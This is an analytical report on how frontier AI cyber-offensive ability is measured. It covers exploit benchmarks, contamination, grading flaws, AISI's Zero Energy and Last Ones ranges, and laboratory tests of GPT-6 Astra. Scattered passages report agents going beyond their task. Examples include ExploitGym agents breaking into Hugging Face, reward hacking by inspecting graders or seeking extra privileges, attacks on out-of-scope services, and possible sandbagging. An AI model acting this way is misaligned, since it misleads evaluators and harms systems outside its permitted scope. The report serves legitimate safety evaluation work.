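| ExploitGym | 869 known vulnerabilities | Code execution through the intended flaw | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs | All six objectives | 88.0% at pass@1, 99.2% at pass@4 |
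| SEC-bench Pro | 183 vulnerabilities in two JavaScript engines | Demonstrating the intended flaw | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges | Retrieving a hidden flag | 45.5% |

The ExploitBench, Sandbox Bench and pass@4 results come from the system card. The other figures come from a copy of OpenAI's launch table in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Penligent, a security vendor, gives the same numbers and attributes them to OpenAI. OpenAI said in its September announcement that the ExploitBench results reflect "Daybreak Blue" access, not the default configuration. Daybreak Blue is one of two access tiers for approved defenders that OpenAI introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Ordinary Astra users would encounter more refusals.

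ExploitGym scores continued to rise after Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives OpenAI's November figures of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra security training, and 32.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber, без участия человека находящую уязвимости* also reports Astra's score of 42.4%. OpenAI described the gain from GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber as 51%, a relative increase that corresponds to 16.4 percentage points.

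ExploitGym scores from different months cannot be compared directly, even when the same company published them all. In June, OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, according to The Hacker News (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber outperformed it on the benchmark, yet in November OpenAI published a score of only 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The test conditions almost certainly changed, perhaps because OpenAI adopted the stricter current version of ExploitGym.

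### Contamination

All 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities are public, and published accounts explain how researchers exploited some of them. OpenAI believes this exposure may have inflated Astra's perfect score. In one case OpenAI describes, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw catalogued in 2023 and failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to execute code. ExploitBench gives such a run full credit because its final check verifies only that the model's code ran, not which flaw it used. ExploitGym uses a judge to reject these substitutions.

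Lee and Brumley designed their random challenges to defeat a model that copies values from a published exploit. The models they observed used general techniques, as a human researcher would, and did not reproduce known exploits word for word. Lee and Brumley did not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Random challenges do not protect against a model that has memorised an entire second vulnerability and writes a new exploit for it.

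Such recall is useful to criminals, since many organisations run software with old flaws, but it is not evidence that a model can find the zero-days that OpenAI's exploit condition requires.

OpenAI responded by assembling 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public after the end of Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, compared with 100% earlier, but the two scores probably measure different things, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI describes the newer results as code-execution rates. Because 39% of 20 is 7.8, which is not a whole number, the figure cannot be the share of vulnerabilities that Astra exploited at least once. It is most likely the share of all attempts that succeeded.

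If Astra had an independent 39% chance of success in every attempt on every vulnerability, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on some vulnerabilities and never on others, the share would stay near 39%. The figure comparable with ExploitBench lies between these two, before any partial credit. Contamination could therefore have a modest or very large effect, and the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

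While working on the newer set, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which the task did not require. They are more direct evidence about the exploit condition than the 39% is, but there is no count of the attempts that failed to produce a zero-day.

Testers can also avoid contamination by using software that has never been public, as in SRE-Bench, or flaws that nobody has disclosed. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, all but one of the flaws were zero-days, and Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets. However, outsiders cannot check such tasks. OpenAI, for example, is withholding the names of the affected software until its makers have dealt with the flaws. Test sets built from recent disclosures age quickly, because the vulnerabilities disclosed in summer 2026 may well be in the training data of Astra's successors.

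### Saturation

OpenAI previously tested models against the High threshold with an internal collection of capture-the-flag exercises and with CVE-Bench, a set of 40 flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The best agents originally exploited at most 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, according to Lee and Brumley. By September 2026, both sets were saturated and OpenAI had retired them.

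ExploitBench, one of their replacements, saturated even faster. Less than four months after Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 vulnerabilities, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the new model as saturating the benchmark. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so ExploitBench can't distinguish Astra's weakest tested setting from its strongest or show whether a later model is better. SRE-Bench was almost saturated when it first appeared in a system card, with a pass@4 score of 99.2%, or all but two of 262 programs solved.

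The main use of isolated-task tests in a threshold decision is to show that a model has not reached the threshold. Once every new model gets full marks, a test can no longer do this, and the developer needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

An overall score can also hide a skill on which a model scores far below the maximum. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the outside laboratory Irregular tested Astra on a suite of isolated challenges. Astra averaged 100% in both vulnerability research and exploitation and simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion, almost unchanged from its predecessor's 51%. Irregular also found that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

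ExploitGym has the opposite problem, because nobody knows its highest achievable score. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Their runs together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Astra's 42.4% would correspond to about 370 of 869, which means that many of the tasks no model solved in May were solvable. If scores later level off at 60%, evaluators will not immediately know whether models have reached the limit of their ability or solved every solvable task.

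### Errors in grading

In SEC-bench Pro, a model must find flaws in V8 and in Firefox's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey, and submit an input that demonstrates each one. To determine whether an input demonstrates the intended flaw or some other fault, the public version's grader runs it on the vulnerable program, on a copy with that flaw repaired, and on the latest release. OpenAI found that this method could not trace submissions to the responsible source code accurately enough, and that the errors limited how high a model could score.

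This kind of limit is easy to confuse with saturation, because strong models get similar scores below 100% even if one of them has solved more tasks. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews the record of the run and checks whether repairing the suspected code makes the input stop working. OpenAI also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. The score in its GPT-5.6 Sol report came from the old grader, so it is not comparable with Astra's 85.4%.

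AI judges also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared two of them with human reviewers on 58 ExploitGym runs. One judge agreed with the humans every time, while the other was wrong twice, both times accepting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. The two judges agreed on 94% of 313 successful runs, and people settled the rest. Lee and Brumley object to AI judges because the result depends partly on the judging model. Their fixed checks always give the same result for the same submission and random settings, but they undercount genuine exploits. An exploit that works in two rounds out of three gets no credit, and the code-execution check rejects some exploits that reach their goal by an unusual route.

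### Shortcuts

The current version of ExploitGym blocks software installation and keeps the environment offline throughout each run. OpenAI says it uses this version to reduce reward hacking, which is earning a score without performing the intended task, and to make escape from the test environment harder. In July, agents running ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face.

To test whether models would leave a hard task for an easier target, OpenAI then took ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed easily attacked services nearby that were outside the permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access them in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. In November GPT-6 Cyber left such services alone in 99.93% of tests. These figures measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, since a model that ignores an easy target may still be able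 to attack it.

Lee and Brumley audited 615 completed ExploitBench runs for shortcuts. They found 429 submissions that contained a fixed value where the grader required a newly computed one. They also flagged 19 cases in which the model tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and two in which it tried to write files outside its permitted folder. None of these earned credit. Without such an audit, readers of a benchmark score have to trust that the model didn't take shortcuts.

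### Scores that are too low

Contamination and shortcuts inflate a score, but several other problems lower it, and these are more dangerous for a threshold decision because they can make a capable model look safe. Refusals are the clearest example. RemoteExploitBench, a test OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Cyber, uses known flaws in programs such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins in a controlled environment, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, failing only one, while Astra refused them all even with Daybreak Blue access. Astra's score of zero therefore doesn't show whether it could do them.

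Safety filters can also lower a model's benchmark score. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks when Wang and colleagues tested it with the filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, it made no progress towards an exploit in any run, and the filters stopped 88.2% of the runs before the model had used any tools. Turning filters off doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training. In the same study, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks under a programme that had switched its filters off.

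A model can also score low because it stops too early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. According to the records of its runs, Opus 4.7 often decided quickly that a flaw was not exploitable and ended the attempt, after 14 minutes on average compared with 67 for the older model. A developer that assessed the new model only by comparing it with the older one might have concluded that it was less dangerous, although its lower score may only reflect that it gave up sooner.

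Small budgets also hide ability. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress on ExploitGym after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in their two-hour test, about half the 25.95% that OpenAI published for it in June. A larger budget is one likely reason, since OpenAI's tests of Astra limit how much text a model may produce but set no time limit. ExploitBench instead limits each attempt to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use, so that a slow connection does not lower a model's score.

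More help can also lower a score. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders during the run, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the engine on 22 vulnerabilities, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical errors. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability therefore have to try several set-ups for each model. A model may also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not detect this reliably in Astra.

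### Why developers keep using them

Benchmarks are easier to repeat and cheaper to run than more realistic tests. Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every software component in ExploitBench so that a laboratory can rebuild the same test years later. Each attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204, or roughly $25,000 for three attempts on each of the 41 vulnerabilities. The same series cost less than $100 with MiniMax M2.7, a much weaker model. A developer can afford to repeat such a test at many points during training, which would be difficult with a test that requires weeks of expert work.

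The risk to others is low as long as the isolation holds. The flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym are already public, so a successful run on the intended flaw does not reveal an undisclosed vulnerability. Sandbox Bench and Astra's two unexpected zero-days are exceptions, and OpenAI has to handle those findings like any other undisclosed vulnerability.

The greatest advantage of benchmarks is that they allow models to be compared under the same conditions. Lee and Brumley gave nine models from six developers the same instructions, tools and number of turns. Benchmarks also record failures, so they give a success rate, unlike a count of discoveries such as the 81 Firefox flaws GPT-6 Cyber found.

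Comparing models on ExploitBench also gave useful early warning. In May, Lee and Brumley wrote that the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models indicated what public models would soon be able to do. By September, OpenAI was releasing a model that had achieved code execution at least once on every vulnerability in the set, even if some of those successes came from recall.

Benchmarks can also support a bottleneck assessment if testers remove refusals and allow a generous budget. A model that cannot exploit a flaw after being told where it is will usually do worse when it has to find one first. But a model free to choose its own flaw may choose an easier one, as ExploitGym's rejected runs suggest. A developer that wants to rule out the exploit condition should therefore count every flag the model retrieves, including those reached through a flaw other than the one specified.

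## Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges test whether a model can link the steps of an attack over hours or days, which isolated tasks do not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from two ranges in 2026. The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a planted attack path, while Zero Energy has much stronger security and no planted path.

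### How a range is built and scored

A range consists of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) connected like a company's network. SpecterOps, the security contractor that built ranges for AISI, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios on its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* and says it can run many ranges at once. Testers can repeat an attack on identical copies of a range and calculate a success rate, which nobody can do with a break-in at a real company.

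The designers choose whether the model starts outside the network and has to break in through whatever the company exposes, or starts with access to internal machines, which security testers call assumed compromise. In the second case, the range measures only what the model does after getting in. The designers also choose an objective that testers can check, such as obtaining a secret that only an administrator can read. If they have planted an attack path, they can divide it into steps and record how many the model completes.

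These tests also need a budget and a stopping rule. Testers often measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run ends when the model reaches the objective, stops on its own or uses up the budget. Some runs end because the test equipment fails, and counting those as model failures would understate the model's ability.

A small gain in reliability at each step can double how often a model completes a long attack. If a model completes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole route with probability *p*ⁿ. On a route of 32 steps, a success rate of 96.3% per step gives a 30% chance of finishing, while 98.4% gives 60%. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed step.

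### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated network attack with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. A human would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts, and it completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

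Mythos Preview's runs were uneven, which the average does not show. Its three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. For a threshold about end-to-end attacks, the number of complete runs is more relevant than the average, which is more useful as an early warning because it can rise before any model completes a run.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the result quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the success rate had doubled. Shah also reports that the newer checkpoint outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*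 shows that GPT-5.5-Cyber, the security version of that model, completed all 32 steps in its best attempt. This result proves that the model can finish the route but doesn't measure how often it does.

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The failure was therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the skills to attack industrial equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

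Success on The Last Ones is also limited evidence. The network contained a planted attack path, so a successful attack was known to be possible. It had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once someone had given it access. Such networks are easier targets than the hardened ones in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

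### What the token budget changes

AISI limited the runs on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached this limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Its success rate of three in ten therefore applies only to runs with this limit.

The token budget also affects how far apart two models appear. The Decoder describes curves of progress against tokens in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply beyond one million tokens. A test that stopped at one million would have missed much of the improvement between these generations. A developer that tested newer models with an old budget could likewise wrongly conclude that little had changed.

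Long runs are expensive, so testers often do fewer of them. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. It tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million. The chart therefore has the least data on several earlier models at the token budgets where recent models differ most.

An attacker would care about the cost per success rather than per attempt. If the average attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*, so a more reliable model can cost less per success even if each attempt costs more. Mythos Preview's ten attempts in April used at most one billion tokens in total and produced three complete attacks, which is at most about 333 million tokens per complete attack.

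### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It then spent five months developing Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it: GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested before its mid-November release.

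The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network divided into corporate, management and research sections. Each has its own Active Directory forest, a separate system for administering accounts and permissions. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

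The model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login details for the company. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. To prove this, it had to supply the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI gave it no hints and kept the tests offline.

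| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI left the run out of the success rate, which is reasonable because the problem was unrelated to the model. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the rate would still have been 92%.

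Many news reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run, which took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much, better indicates what an attacker could expect.

The medians also show how much a success rate depends on the stopping rule. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run just short of that, about half of the twelve successes would have become failures. A 40-hour limit would have cut GPT-6 Astra's successes from eleven to at most five, because at least six of its runs took 42.6 hours or longer. Neither limit would have changed the models' abilities, but a reader who saw only the success rates might have thought the models unreliable.

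### What the absence of a planted path adds

Zero Energy has no planted attack path. On a range that has one, a model may succeed by recognising a familiar type of weakness that the designers left for it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the objective. The models therefore used weaknesses that specialists had missed while trying to build a secure network, and many weaknesses in real companies arise the same way.

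This design makes failures harder to interpret. Before the first success, nobody could be sure that Zero Energy had a solution, so a failed run might have meant that no route existed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed every attempt, and those failures became informative once the newer models had shown that a route existed. AISI also had no planned sequence of steps for measuring how far a failed run had progressed.

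News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI believes the results support the conclusion that both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The results are mainly evidence about the attack condition, which covers planning and carrying out a complete attack. OpenAI had based Astra's September rating on the exploit condition instead.

The results fit some parts of the attack condition better than others. The models clearly devised and executed their attacks without help. Their strategies were new in the sense that their training data could not have described a solution to Zero Energy. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models may still have relied on individual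 techniques remembered from training.

AISI told the models which part of the network to control and what would prove that they controlled it. A real attacker might instead ask for the company's research, and the model would have to work out where it was and which account could open it. The attack also ended at control of that part of the network, so the range didn't test theft or disruption, though an administrator's access would make both much easier.

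### The limits of the test

AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. This is the right choice for a threshold decision, but the results do not show what an ordinary user could get the models to do. Any protection the safeguards provide may be temporary, since the NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to have comparable abilities during 2027.

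Help Net Security reports that AISI switched off Windows' virtualization-based security, including Credential Guard, because it worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard isolates stored login secrets, which makes it harder for an attacker who controls one machine to use those secrets on others. Its absence may have made it easier for the models to move through the network. AISI would have to repeat the test with the protection on, perhaps on physical computers, to find out how much this affected the success rate.

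The software was also more than two months out of date. Its patches dated from before September 2026, and Diario TI dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. Zero Energy therefore did not meet a strict definition of a hardened target, which requires current patches. This would matter most if the models had used a flaw that a later update repaired, which AISI could check by testing each weakness they used against fully updated machines. Many real organisations take longer than two months to install updates, so the old patches weaken the result more as evidence about hardened targets than as evidence about typical ones.

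The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. It had no cloud identity service, no real users and none of the old systems common in most organisations. AISI acknowledged that such a network is unusual today, according to Help Net Security. It is unclear whether these simplifications helped the models. A larger network takes longer to explore, and a cloud service may add protections the models did not face. But users can be deceived, and a forgotten server may offer a much easier way in than anything on a new network.

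A misconfigured router in the range probably affects the interpretation of the results most. AISI had intended the models to compromise outward-facing machines before they could reach protected internal ones. Instead, the models could connect to internal systems directly from their starting machine, though without login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI calling this a position of assumed compromise. The results are therefore strong evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt even with the misconfiguration, so the range was not easy. Real networks contain similar mistakes, but AISI didn't set out to test whether a model could find one, and its own review had missed this one.

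### The effect of absent defenders

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, so it was better defended than The Last Ones. It had no security operations centre, a team that monitors and responds to alerts, and no AI system doing that job. Software might block a particular action, but nobody would notice a pattern across actions, disconnect a machine or change stolen passwords.

This absence matters more the longer an attack lasts. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, during which the model could experiment, fail and try again without anyone reacting. In a monitored company, each failed experiment could have drawn attention. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks such attacks would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders act in time, Diario TI reports. GPT-6.2 Astra's shorter runs would give defenders less time to act. These models may also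 be weaker at avoiding detection, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse on evasion than on simulated network attacks in Irregular's tests.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) proposes adding AI defenders that watch the network, strengthen its settings and respond during an attack. On ranges without these defenders, it reports attacker success rates between 41% and 100%, depending on the scenario. Some of these ranges were professional or military exercises with more than 20 machines. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, published by the security software company Alias Robotics, claims that the company's automated defender reduced attackers' success rates to between 0% and 55%, and stopped attackers completely in several military-grade configurations.

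If the claim is right, adding a defender can change an attacker's result from frequent success to complete failure. However, the company has a commercial interest in automated defence, and the two ranges of figures don't show how much the defender helped in any one scenario. Its defender closed network connections and changed rules during the attack. A real company can't do this as freely, because closing a connection may also stop its staff from working, and a simulated network without users doesn't capture that disruption.

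Adding defenders would also make results harder to compare over time. Human teams differ in skill and learn from one attack to the next. Tests with AI defenders are easier to repeat, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* points out that the same improvements in AI benefit both attackers and defenders. If testers upgrade the defender, a model's lower score may reflect a stronger opponent, but if they keep an old one, strong attackers will eventually beat it every time. Testers could reduce the problem by running each new model against both a fixed defender and the best current one.

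AISI could ask experienced analysts to review the alerts from its existing successful attack runs, without knowing the outcome, and mark the point at which they would have intervened. This would help distinguish an attack that was hard to detect from one that succeeded only because nobody was watching, though it would not show how a model adapts to resistance.

### Why AISI calls the results a floor

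AISI regards its findings as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. Help Net Security reports that AISI expects the models could do better with improved scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding them. AISI did not test what people could achieve with the models' help. Engadget quotes AISI's view that the new behaviour it saw suggests abilities beyond those it reported.

The offline setting is another reason to expect models to be more capable in real attacks than in these tests. An attacker on the internet can look up documentation, download tools and read about recently disclosed flaws. AISI previously gave models internet access in some tests for this reason, but its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents used it to act outside their task in a small number of runs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and introduced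 real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Restricting access makes testing safer, but it can also make a model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

The results are a "floor" only for what the models can do under the conditions of the test. Better elicitation could hardly raise a success rate of 12 out of 12, though it might make the attacks faster or allow success on a harder network. It would not correct for the missing security team or the router mistake, which made the network easier to attack. The results can be a minimum estimate of performance on Zero Energy and still overestimate performance against a well-monitored company with current patches.

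Haigh discussed that second possibility in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which appeared alongside AISI's results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He wrote that they also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

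That warning still applies despite the number of successful runs, because all 23 were attacks on the same network. They show that the models can repeat a success there, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of other networks that the models could take over. That estimate would require tests on many networks with different designs, products and defences. Ten runs on each of ten networks would give a better estimate than a hundred runs on one.

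Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Help Net Security reports that he considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. A model may fail against a well-defended bank and still succeed against a company with weaker settings and nobody on duty at night. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, so his judgement about weaker companies is stronger evidence of present danger than of Critical capability.

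### How quickly the range was solved

AISI had expected no publicly released model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said after the results that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". CursDeGuvernare reports that progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during the year.

Zero Energy was close to saturation from its first use. It still separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two Astra models from each other by time and cost, but a stronger successor could not achieve a higher success rate. Because a range like this takes months to build, developers and testers need to start on the next one before models solve the current one.

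According to Mathur, AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly and to offer two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Comparing results from the two would show how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's success depended on the access that the router mistake gave it. A model that succeeded only from the inside would still be dangerous to any company where an attacker already had access, for example through a stolen laptop or a deceived employee.

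## Attacks on current software and devices in a laboratory

In a laboratory test on a current product, the model attacks something people already use, such as a browser, a database or a phone. Zero Energy's designers, by contrast, built the network, although they planted no attack path in it. Tests on current products are most directly relevant to the exploit condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

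### Testing without a known answer

The tester cannot grade an attack on current software or devices against a reference solution, because nobody knows whether a solution exists. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that deals with this by giving every model the same starting position and objective and leaving it to find its own route. Each challenge has three parts. The environment is the real system under attack, such as a physical phone, a router or a hosted service. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading a protected file or running code on a server. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget.

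The model must retrieve a flag to prove that it succeeded. Experts then study the record of the run to see what the model did, and give separate credit for partial progress. Irregular also plants markers that reveal such progress. For example, it may install an app with an unusual name on a phone and ask the model to attack through the browser, which has no legitimate way to detect installed apps. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective. After the run, the tester reports any new flaw to the software's maintainer.

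Testing on unknown flaws largely solves the contamination problem. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. The tester still has to check that the flaw was unknown. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run that began 55 minutes after the target's maintainers added a fix to their public code. The model noticed the fix, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and retrieved the flag about five hours after the fix appeared. The maintainers released the corrected version four days later.

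No user could have installed a patched release during that run, so the exploit would have been as useful to an attacker as any zero-day. But the maintainers knew about the flaw, so the exploit should not count towards a threshold that specifies zero-days. Searching public code and bug reports as they stood at the time of the run would settle most such cases. This search matters most when the model has web access.

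### OpenAI's tests of Astra

In ordinary AI-assisted security research, a person points the model at a promising part of a program, suggests ideas and steers it away from dead ends. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it let its experts supervise the run for safety and check whether the results were genuine, but barred them from sharing expert knowledge or influencing where Astra looked.

Astra received the target's source code, compiled versions of the program, common tools for inspecting software and an instruction stating the goal. It had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are further instances of the model. The targets were widely used products, including a browser and an operating-system kernel.

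In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines a web page. The experts then discovered that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

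The success against the official release is much stronger evidence than the first success, because it shows that the attack did not depend on the missing protections. It required a second request from the experts, but that request corrected the target and gave Astra no help with the method, so it does little to weaken the claim that Astra worked by itself. Under a strict reading of "without human intervention", the request should still be reported, since an unsupervised model might have stopped at 29 hours with an exploit that failed on users' machines.

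In the operating-system test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need some access to the machine to use the exploit, so it covers a later stage of an attack than initial entry. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws, but the system card published two days later describes an exploit that used one. Combining flaws is usually harder, so the discrepancy affects how much skill the result demonstrates. The announcement also did not mention the protections missing from the first browser build.

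Elapsed hours are only a rough measure of effort. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout, the 41 hours spent on the browser would amount to more than 2,600 hours of model time. An attacker with a small budget might not be able to repeat the result.

OpenAI ran "several" of these tests and described two successes. Readers do not know how many other targets Astra attacked, or how often it failed. Two products are also few for a threshold that specifies "many" systems, although browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended products.

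### Checking that the target was hardened

The browser test shows how easily experts can be wrong about a target's protections. Other laboratory results raise the same doubt, for different reasons.

| Target | Gap in its protections | What the model achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, first build (OpenAI) | Some production protections missing | Code execution outside the sandbox |
| Browser, official release (OpenAI) | None reported | The same result |
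| Browser (Irregular) | Content sandbox switched off | Code execution inside one process |
| Imitation of a Firefox 147 process (Anthropic) | No process sandbox or other outer defences | 181 working exploits |
| FreeBSD server (Anthropic) | Standard protections did not cover the affected code | Full control from anywhere on the internet |
| Linux, two older flaws (Anthropic) | Attack needed a permission that most hardened machines disable | Full control for an ordinary user |

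Irregular acknowledges that Astra's browser exploit would not fully compromise a browser in its usual configuration, because the attacker would also have to escape the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues state that all the exploits in their article work on fully hardened systems with every defence enabled, but the details they give don't support so broad a claim. They note that the 181 exploits ran against an imitation of part of Firefox, and that the two Linux exploits they describe in full depend on a non-default setting.

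The FreeBSD result differs because nobody had weakened the target. FreeBSD is an operating system used on many servers, and its normal protections happened to leave the flawed code exposed. Claude Mythos Preview successfully attacked a real product as people use it, but did not have to overcome the protections that usually make such an attack difficult. The result is good evidence of danger to FreeBSD users, but weaker evidence of danger to hardened targets in general.

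A list of enabled settings is therefore not enough to show that a target was hardened. The tester should also record which protections stood between the model and its objective, and whether the model had to defeat them. The tester should then run the finished exploit on a fresh installation of the official release, preferably one set up by someone who did not build the test environment. OpenAI's experts did the most important part of this check when they moved to the stable release.

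Irregular concluded that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, which seems to contradict OpenAI's results. They could both be right if the two teams attacked different products, allowed different budgets or set different standards for "hardened". Outsiders cannot compare the tests because OpenAI keeps its product names and detailed configurations secret. OpenAI had both sets of results when it rated Astra Critical.

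### What FrontierCyber measured

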